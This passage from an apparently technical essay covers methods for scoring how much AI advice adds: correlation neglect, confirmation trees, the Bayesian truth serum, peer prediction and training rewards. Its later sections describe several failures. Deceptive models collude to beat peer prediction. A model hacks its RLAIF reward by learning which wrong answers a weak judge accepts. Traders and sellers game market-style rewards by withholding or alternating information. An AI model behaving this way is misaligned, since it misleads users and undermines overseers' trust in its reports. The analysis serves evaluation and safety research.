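The advice added nothing, and misusing it worsened the person's score by about 0.02. If the AI had reached 70% from separate, equally reliable evidence, 84% would have been correct. The person's estimate changes by the same amount in both cases, so an evaluator needs outcomes to tell whether they used the advice well.

Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI each draw on a pool of clues about some unknown quantity. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person correctly judges how reliable the AI is but assumes that none of its clues are familiar. If λ is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, it helps only if its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, exceeds

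$$(2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H),$$

where τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew at the start and τ_H is the precision of the person's own evidence.

For example, let both of these equal 1, so that the person's expected squared error alone is 0.5, and let two thirds of the AI's clues be familiar. The AI then helps a person who neglects the overlap only if its precision is above 0.67. If its precision is 0.5, ideal use of its advice would reduce the error to 0.483, but this person ends up with 0.507. If its precision is 1, the same person's error falls to 0.481. A weak advisor whose clues are mostly familiar can thus make the person's judgement worse, even though some of its clues are new.

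The radiologists seem to have made this mistake along with another. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own opinions. In the model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This double counting can explain why the AI sometimes made their diagnoses worse. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain it alone, because that would still move a diagnosis in the right direction, but not far enough.

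Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a radiologist who has examined the X-ray gives one patient a 5% chance of having it. The AI predicts 40%, but it used only the image and detected nothing that the radiologist missed. Because 40% is above the base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, and a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise the estimate to 12%. The results fit this pattern. The AI's predictions helped when they confidently ruled a condition out, but hurt when they were uncertain or when the radiologist had already confidently ruled it out.

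Correcting only one of the two mistakes could backfire. If the person in the first example had given the AI's opinion half its proper weight, they would have raised their forecast to 78% instead of 84%, and the loss would have been less than 0.01. Teaching such a person to trust the AI more, without explaining that it had read the same report, would make their forecasts worse.

### Keeping the judgements apart

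*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied another approach, the hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't ask people to combine the opinions. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. Nobody in these studies had followed the tree's procedure, so they simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

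Most of the difference came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more than it lost.

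The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because its result is always the majority vote of two people and an AI, while the alternative is one person with an AI. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the second person's knowledge. A fairer test would also give the advised person a human colleague to consult. The second person also adds expense, and was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

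The tree also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. People could identify fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. If their errors were independent, the tree would be right about 69% of the time, much worse than following the AI. The tree clearly lost in only three of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations, all on this task.

Separate judgements aren't necessarily statistically independent. If the same blurry image misleads a person and an AI, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the tree will accept it. This may be why the second person so often sided with the AI when it was wrong. The procedure still gives an evaluator the clean record of people's and the AI's judgements needed to estimate ACIV.

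### Scoring written advice

Most AI advice is prose, with no probability to put into a formula. If there are thousands of cases, an evaluator can train a model to predict outcomes from the text. Guo and colleagues did this with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the outcome. They found that the reports and the AI's predictions each contained information about the outcome that the other lacked. With few cases, a flexible model can memorise which text went with which outcome and make any advice look perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reduce this risk by grouping similar texts and checking the results on cases left out of training.

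For smaller sets of questions, an evaluator can use either a panel of people randomly assigned to texts or a fixed reader, which is the same language model given the same instructions throughout.

1. Give the reader the question and the reference forecast, and record its probability.
2. Show it one text and record its probability again. The text is either the advice, a placebo of similar length and style that contains nothing relevant, or a restatement of the consensus that is as fluent and confident as the advice.
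3. Once the outcomes are known, compare the improvement in the reader's score for each kind of text.

Suppose the reader's Brier score starts at 0.210 and falls to 0.207 after the placebo, 0.198 after the restatement and 0.180 after the advice. The advice appears to have improved the score by 0.030, but a well-written restatement of what the reader already had would have improved it by 0.012. The advice is therefore credited with the remaining 0.018.

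*Explanations are a Means to an End* reports that, for the hotel reviews, highlighting the words behind an AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while a placebo that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Without the placebo, an evaluator would have attributed the whole 10-point gain to the content of the explanation. According to Berger and colleagues, the people who saw random highlighting also saw the AI's predicted answer, so some of the 7 points could come from that answer if the comparison group didn't see it.

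A language model is a convenient reader because it can read each text without having seen the others, whereas a person can't forget what they have just read. As with simulated experts, the questions should resolve after the model's training data ends. The score also depends on the reader's prior knowledge. A reader that is the same model as the advisor may gain little from advice that would be new to most people, while a much weaker reader may gain from advice that any professional would find obvious. Testing a few readers of different ability would show how much the score varies with the reader, and a sample of human readers would show whether prose affects the model as it affects people.

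The raw improvement is how much this reader gained, minus any loss from overreacting to a persuasive argument. To estimate how much an ideal reader could have gained, the evaluator can put the reader's probabilities from before and after reading the advice into the log-odds regression used for encompassing tests.

These figures may differ a great deal when the advice is a summary. Like any advice computed from the reference, a one-page summary of a 300-page report adds nothing for an ideal decider who has read and understood the whole report. Real people can gain a lot from the summary, because they would never have found the important paragraph on page 212. For this kind of advice, the experiment with actual readers matters more than the theoretical maximum.

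### Advice for a particular person, and what it costs

How much an advisor adds depends on what the person already knows, so the most accurate advisor isn't always the most useful. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) argues for training advisors to complement a particular expert and to account for which advice that expert is likely to accept. Unlike most evaluations, it also counts the time experts spend on advice that contradicts them.

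Suppose a doctor sees 80 common cases and 20 rare ones, and is right about 95% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. That makes 88 correct diagnoses. One AI is right about 97% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. A second AI is right about 70% of the common cases and 90% of the rare ones, but gives advice only on the rare ones. Every diagnosis is a yes/no answer, the doctor and the AIs make errors independently, and each disagreement takes ten minutes to resolve.

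| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, on all 100 cases | 89.6% | 74% |
| Correct diagnoses if the doctor follows its advice | 89.6 | 94 |
| Disagreements | about 16 | about 8 |
| Minutes spent per extra correct diagnosis | about 99 | about 14 |

The second AI is much less accurate overall, but it helps the doctor more and takes less time. To see this, an evaluator would need the doctor's own answers, grouped by type of case, and a record of the time spent. An average over all doctors might hide the difference, because another doctor could have the opposite strengths.

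Wolczynski and colleagues tested their approach on real datasets with simulated experts, and found that advisors trained this way added more value than conventional ones. Training an advisor to be convincing risks teaching it to agree, because people readily give credit for agreement. Their objective limits this risk because it rewards better final decisions, and an advisor that only repeats the expert's decision can't improve it. Agreement can improve a probability estimate, however, since independent confirmation can justify moving from 70% to 84%.

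An advisor that sometimes withholds its advice should be evaluated on all cases, including those where it gave none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with all of an AI's predictions, and with some predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more diagnoses. The experiment withheld every incorrect prediction and a few correct ones, which was possible only because the researchers knew the answers. A real advisor would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would sometimes withhold advice that the clinician needed.

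Agarwal and colleagues considered a more drastic division of labour, in which a computer uses the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. After accounting for the cost of radiologists' time, they found that most cases should go to either the AI alone or an unaided radiologist. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

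## Scoring advice when no outcome will settle the question

Almost every measure so far needs an outcome, or at least a later consensus, to score the advice against. Many requests for advice never produce either. Nobody will observe what would have happened under a policy the government rejected, and people may never agree on whether a legal argument is sound. For such questions, evaluators usually score the advice against somebody's opinion.

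### Opinions as an answer key

Suppose a judge marks answers against its own, which are right 80% of the time. An advisor that copies the judge scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 80%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when language models graded other models on multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong.

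A majority vote replaces one judge's opinion with a panel's, so the advisor scores best by copying the panel. If the advisor belongs to the panel, it also gets credit for agreeing with itself. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) calculates that, in a panel of five, including a member's own score in the average makes its deviation from the average 20% smaller. Comparing each member with the average of the others removes the credit for self-agreement, but an advisor that notices something the others missed still loses marks.

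An expert rubric lists the points that a good answer should contain, such as a warning about a drug interaction. Rubrics make graders look at the substance of an answer, but the points come from what the experts already knew. If a rubric has ten points, an advisor that covers nine and adds a correct point nobody had thought of will score below an advisor that covers all ten. The grader can also shape the list. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that the medical benchmark HealthBench refined its criteria for its grader.

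To credit something new, an evaluator has to subtract what people already expected, as a skill score subtracts the reference score. Without an outcome, the only expectations the evaluator can subtract are those about other people's answers.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each respondent two things: their own answer, and what share of the group will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For a respondent who gives answer *k*, the full score is

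$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this respondent's prediction for answer *j*. The second term, weighted by α, rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

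Suppose 100 specialists say whether a popular teaching method works. Seventy say yes, and they predict that 90% of the group will agree with them. Thirty say no, and they correctly predict a 70–30 split. The table gives the scores with α equal to 1.

| | Yes (70 people) | No (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 70% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 83.5% | 13.9% |
| Score for the answer | −0.18 | +0.77 |
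| Score for the prediction | −0.15 | 0 |
| Total | −0.33 | +0.77 |

"No" scores higher because 30% of people gave that answer, about twice the share the group predicted. If everyone had predicted the 70–30 split, both answers would have scored zero. Repeating a consensus therefore scores zero when the whole group already knows the consensus.

Honest answers score well because a respondent's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Someone who doubts the method has a reason, which believers lack, to expect other doubters, so the doubter should expect "no" to be more common than the group predicts. The same reasoning applies to believers. Prelec showed that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority. The result requires a large group with a common prior, meaning that everyone would have the same expectations about the group's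 opinions if they set their own opinion aside.

An honest opinion can still be wrong. If a false rumour had convinced the 30 doubters and the other 70 had never heard it, "no" would still score 0.77. An evaluator who sees only the answers and predictions can't tell that such a group lacks a common prior.

### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turned the score into a rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than people predict. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large historic city. The people who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered.

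To see why the rule works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. A majority vote gives "yes" either way. Suppose respondents know these figures and initially consider both cases equally likely. After taking their own opinion into account, those who say yes predict a 78% yes vote, and those who say no predict 66%. If Philadelphia were not the capital, the average prediction would be 73% but only 60% would say yes, so "no" would be surprisingly popular and the rule would choose it. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be 77% and 90% would say yes, so the rule would choose "yes".

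Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on the capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, most predictions were close to an even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

In the art study, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person, the same double counting that misled the radiologists. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high valuation when only about a quarter of the panel voted for one.

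The rule has done much worse with language models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five open models on four sets of yes/no questions and found no consistent improvement over a single answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the rule was wrong 80% of the time. It works only when a minority knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong, which rarely happened with the models. They were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct ones.

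In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, though each reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that the truth serum performs poorly because language models have less of the systematic bias that it corrects in human crowds. Their main proof assumes that models make mistakes independently, but most measurements contradict this.

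### Peer prediction with language models

An evaluator can use a separate model to predict respondents' answers instead of asking the respondents to predict each other. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers.

1. Several participant models answer the same question. One is the source, whose answer receives the score, and another is the target.
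2. A third model, the expert, sees the question and three earlier questions with the target's answers to them. It assigns a probability to the answer that the target actually gave.
3. The expert repeats this after also seeing the source's answers to all four questions.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first:

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t).$$

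5. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 40% to 80%, the source scores 0.69. An answer that leaves it at 40% scores 0, and one that lowers it to 10% scores −1.39. The expert never has to decide who is right, so it can be much less capable than the participants.

The expected score has the same form as contribution under the log score, with the target's answer in place of the outcome and what the expert already expected in place of the reference. A source therefore gets no credit if it only tells the expert what the expert expected everyone to say.

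Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by distorting its answer while the others stay honest, because distortion can't increase the information an answer carries about anyone else's. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof again assumes a common prior about how the participants' answers are related, here shared by participants and experts. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few methods of this kind offer good incentives without assumptions about what the participants know.

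A second theorem allows different priors, provided that the participants and experts are representative samples of one population. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by deceiving once the numbers of participants and experts both reach

$$\frac{16L}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{L}{\epsilon}+\frac{a}{\delta}\right).$$

Here *a* is the number of possible answers, and *L* is the sum of a limit on how much one answer can reveal about another and a limit on how far two priors can differ. If both limits are 1 nat, ε is 0.1, δ is 5% and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them, though smaller groups than the formula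 requires may be enough in practice.

### Weak experts and strong participants

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. An expert model with 135 million parameters scored these answers, and the damaged model learned from 120,000 pairs of them to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, and worked better than training on quality ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, three of the four copies were honest, so most of the answers the expert had to predict were honest.

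In tests of how well scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The proposed explanation is that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on the answer it is given, so honest answers help it more and misleading ones harm it more.

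An evaluator of advice also needs to know whether correct answers score higher. The next table gives the correlation between score and correctness for experts and judges of different sizes, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. These correlations tend to be low because each answer is marked simply right or wrong.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
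|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With small models, peer prediction worked better than a judge. With the largest expert, it scored correct answers lower than wrong ones, so an evaluator who switched to a larger expert could reverse the ranking of answers without knowing it. The largest judge also did better than peer prediction with any expert. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when every trustworthy judge is much weaker than the advisor.

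Relative size doesn't fully explain the results either. When a 3-billion-parameter expert assessed 7-billion-parameter participants from the same family, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one only 44% of the time. When a 7-billion-parameter expert assessed 1.5-billion-parameter participants, the figure was 81%.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The low correlation in the humanities is discouraging because questions that no outcome will settle are more common there than in mathematics.

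### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Ten models share a misconception and give the wrong answer, M, while an eleventh, the advisor, gives the right answer, X. For peer prediction, consider two experts. The first is unaware of the misconception. It starts at 50% for each answer and moves to 80% for whichever answer the source gives. The second knows that models tend to say M. Its estimate for M starts at 90% and moves to 91% after seeing M or 81% after seeing X. For the truth serum, the table shows only the score for the answer.

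| Method | Each of the ten (wrong) | The advisor (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the other models | 90% | 0% |
| Truth serum, if all predict 95% for M | −0.04 | +0.60 |
| Truth serum, if all predict 85% for M | +0.07 | −0.50 |
| Peer prediction, unaware expert | +0.33 | −0.92 |
| Peer prediction, aware expert | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Scoring against the unaware expert rewards the shared mistake, because each wrong answer helps predict the others. Scoring against the aware expert removes that reward, as it should, but still gives the advisor a negative score. The Bayesian truth serum can reward the advisor, but only if the models expected even less dissent than there was.

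None of these methods uses the correct answer, so every number would be the same if the ten models were right and the advisor wrong. A lone dissenter with a baseless view would also earn 0.60 from the truth serum when everyone predicts 95% agreement with the prevailing view.

An explanation could help the advisor under peer prediction. If the advisor wrote that most models will say M because they overlook some exception, the unaware expert might raise its estimate for M from 50% to 80%, earning the advisor 0.47 against each of the ten. This fits Qiu and colleagues' argument that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But an advisor that predicted the popular answer without knowing the right one could earn the same score.

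### How often models err together

Models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a higher rate, 87%, for the models in its 2026 benchmark. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

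Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard approximation converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

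$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For *k* = 3 judges, this gives 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to nine models from seven families and gets 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so the models may have been correct on some of the 51 questions and the majority mistaken.

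Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% if their errors are independent, 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activations. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

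Agreement between models is sometimes good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement picked out correct solutions better than other selection methods on every benchmark that still had room for improvement, and attributes this to models making different errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues provide a clue about when agreement is likely to help. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of a model's wrong answers, compared with 65% to 87% on an easier set of problems. Models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but two models that are wrong on a yes/no question have to agree. Questions about whether to follow a course of action are usually closer to yes/no questions.

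### Collusion and empty agreement

Participants can also agree on something other than the truth because doing so raises their scores. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one or two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive participant would on average have scored higher by switching to honesty. The equilibrium theorem doesn't cover groups that change their answers together.

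There are also equilibria in which nobody says anything useful. If every participant always answers "it depends", the expert can predict each answer perfectly without seeing the source, so everyone scores zero. No participant can score higher by changing only their own answer, because no answer can improve a perfect prediction. The group would score higher if everyone were honest, but participants that learn by trial and error might never discover this. A group that consistently swapped "yes" and "no" could also score as high as an honest one, once the expert had learned the swap.

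Models may get credit they haven't earned even without coordinating. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. An expert that didn't know about these shared habits would find one model's choice useful for predicting another's, and would give credit for it.

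### Checking the score on questions with known answers

Because of these problems, an evaluator should test any such score on questions with known answers before trusting it on questions without them. Qiu and colleagues recommend using such a test to choose the expert. Hossain and colleagues use a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

The test set needs many questions on which the consensus was wrong. If the consensus is right on 90% of the questions, a score that rewards agreement will favour the right answer on 90% of them and look excellent. The other 10% show whether the score rewards advice that improves on the consensus, and collecting 50 of those would take about 500 ordinary questions. An evaluator could instead look for them directly, for example among experiments whose results surprised most specialists. These questions should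 be too recent for the models to have learned the answers in training, and similar in subject and format to the ones that no outcome will settle.

Evaluators can also check the score by including dummy advisors known to contribute nothing, such as one that repeats the majority answer, one that always contradicts it, and a group whose members all give the same vague reply. If any of them earns a clearly positive average, the score is measuring something other than contribution.

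Errors that two models share can be partly detected without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, but it misses the 4 pairs in which both models accepted only the false claim. It will therefore detect a smaller share of these errors in models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

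## Using contribution as a reward in training and oversight

A developer who can measure contribution may want to train an advisor to provide more of it. One safe way to do this is to take a proper score and subtract the score of a reference forecast that the advisor can't affect. The advisor then still gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Suppose the reference is a consensus forecast of 70%. An advisor that agrees with the consensus earns zero by repeating it, and if it says 80% to look original, it expects to lose 0.01 (0.1 squared) in Brier score. If it really believes 80%, it expects to gain 0.01 by saying so.

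This reward doesn't encourage originality any more than a plain accuracy score does. Group-relative policy optimisation, a common way to train language models, samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the same reference score from every answer's score lowers the average by the same amount, so the training signal doesn't change, just as a leaderboard's ranking doesn't. *DualCast* (2026) uses this method to train the slower, reasoning mode of a financial forecasting system, with a reward that includes improvement over the system's own fast forecast. If that term is a plain difference in error, and every sampled answer is compared with the same fast forecast, it has the same effect as rewarding accuracy.

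The subtraction does matter when the advisor can stay silent or when research reduces its reward, because silence then earns zero. If a search reduces the reward by the equivalent of 0.005 in Brier score, it is worth doing only when the advisor expects its forecast to end up about 7 percentage points or more from the reference, since 0.07 squared is about 0.005.

### Rewards that distort the report

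Suppose ten advisors all believe the consensus of 70%, and the one with the best score on the question wins a prize. If they all say 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. If one says 71% instead, it has a 70% chance of winning outright, because it wins whenever the event happens, and it worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The others have the same incentive, so a prize for rank encourages advisors to report forecasts that none of them believe.

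A bonus for disagreement is no better. If the evaluator adds 0.2 times the distance from a consensus of 70%, an advisor that agrees with the consensus can say 80%, losing 0.01 on accuracy and gaining 0.02 from the bonus. It would score the same by saying 60%, so the user learns nothing from the direction of its disagreement.

Letting the advisor choose its questions can reduce what the user learns, even if every report is honest. Suppose an advisor correctly differs from the reference by 20 points on 10 questions and by 5 points on 90 others. Its expected gain is 0.04 on each of the 10 and 0.0025 on each of the 90, for a total of 0.625. If the developer rewards the average gain per answered question, the advisor scores highest by answering only the 10, and the user loses more than a third of the total gain. Rewarding the total over a fixed list, with zero for each unanswered question, removes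 this incentive.

The rumour example showed how an advisor can score higher by making the reference worse. A trained advisor might do this without spreading rumours. If the reference is the user's opinion at the start of each conversation, an advisor that talks to the same person every day can score higher tomorrow by leaving something out today. A system like the one in *DualCast* would have a similar problem if training also altered the fast mode.

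Rewarding the gain in an encompassing test would also be a mistake. That test gives Advisor C full credit for information that its numbers misstate, which is useful in an evaluation. But an advisor that subtracted every probability from 100%, telling users 10% when its estimate was 90%, would also get full credit, because the regression would reverse the sign of the coefficient.

### Prices and approval as rewards

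Outcomes provide an unbiased but noisy reward. Suppose the consensus probability of an event is 70% and an advisor correctly says 80%. The advisor gains 0.05 over the consensus if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. Training therefore penalizes a correct improvement one time in five, and the penalty is three times the usual reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids this noise by using prices from busy prediction markets as the correct answers, and reports better learning. But if the price comes from the same moment as the forecast, the advisor that correctly believed 80% would learn to give the market's 70% instead. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, since prices can reflect herding and traders' mistakes. That may be a good choice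 for a developer who wants accurate forecasts from a small model, but it is a bad one for a developer who wants forecasts that improve on the market.

A third option is to reward the process. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained agents with a rubric that, among other things, penalises changes of probability that the evidence doesn't support. On Alpha, which measures performance relative to a prediction market, the untrained model scored −0.087 and the best trained agent scored −0.012, still below the market. Most of that improvement came from training on examples before the rubric was introduced, which raised the score to −0.028.

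When no outcome or price is available, developers often reward whatever a judge approves of. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using votes from a weaker judge model as the reward. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept.

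They then added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward rose as the judge's approval of the solution fell. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near that peak through much more training. But the critic's reward also depended on the judge, which favoured length, so in early runs with no word limit its critiques grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem.

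### Market making

Another approach is to reward changes of mind. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a training method with one person and two models, here called the predictor and the trader.

1. The predictor estimates what probability the person will give at the end.
2. The trader sees the estimate and writes an argument designed to change it as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
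4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The predictor's reward depends on how well its estimates matched that probability. The trader's reward for each argument is the distance the estimate moved.

The developer then discards the trader and keeps the predictor as an advisor.

Suppose the predictor starts at 40%. A misleading argument raises its estimate to 70%, which earns the trader 0.30, and a rebuttal lowers it to 45%, which earns another 0.25. The person also ends at 45%, so the predictor loses for its 70% estimate. With enough training, it should learn to predict the rebuttal and keep its estimate near 45% after the misleading argument, which would then earn the trader almost nothing.

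This protection fails if no rebuttal would convince the person. The person then finishes at 70%, the trader keeps its 0.30, and the predictor learns to predict 70% from the start. Neither reward depends on the truth, so the method rewards movement toward a persuasive error as much as movement toward a correct answer. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one.

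A trader that planned ahead could also release arguments for alternating sides, moving the estimate from 50% to 60% and back and earning 0.10 for each move. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, the two moves would earn nothing in total. To prevent this strategy, Hubinger requires a trader that optimizes only for its next argument, and suggests having the person check, with the predictor's help, whether it is planning further ahead. It isn't clear that anyone could train or verify such a model.

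A commenter on the post pointed out that the trader earns nothing once the predictor gives the right answer immediately, and that it could earn more by choosing at random which facts to reveal, so that the predictor could never predict what the person would end up reading. Hubinger replied that a trader of the required kind wouldn't take this into account. Much of the method's promise therefore depends on the trader meeting that requirement.

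Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version in which two copies of a model played the two roles, with no person involved. They compared the predictor's first and last answers on five sets of questions. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 percentage points, but gpt-oss-20b got worse on four of the five. The experiment shows that objections can improve some models' answers. It doesn't show whether the rewards encourage honesty, because nobody trained the models on them.

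### The marginal-value mechanism

Market making rewards an argument as soon as it changes the estimate. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) instead proposes waiting until all the arguments have been made and then judging what each one was worth.

In one example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller knows a striking claim that would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the event happens, a forecast of 40% scores 1.39 nats higher than the original 10%, while a forecast of 20% scores only 0.69 nats higher. A seller who is paid according to this improvement will leave out the context.

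The expected gains show this more strongly. The table gives them first as the buyer would estimate them from what they had heard, then at the 20% that both facts together support.

| What the seller reveals | Buyer's forecast | Gain estimated by the buyer (nats) | Gain given both facts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 40% | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Claim and context | 20% | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The buyer would pay seven times as much for the claim alone, although it leaves them worse off than hearing nothing.

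In the proposed mechanism, copies of the same model take turns adding information. After each addition, the evaluator records the decision they would now make. Write $a_n$ for the decision after the first *n* pieces, *U* for its payoff, and $c_n$ for the cost of piece *n*. Once nobody wants to add anything more, piece *n* earns

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all the information}\right] - c_n.$$

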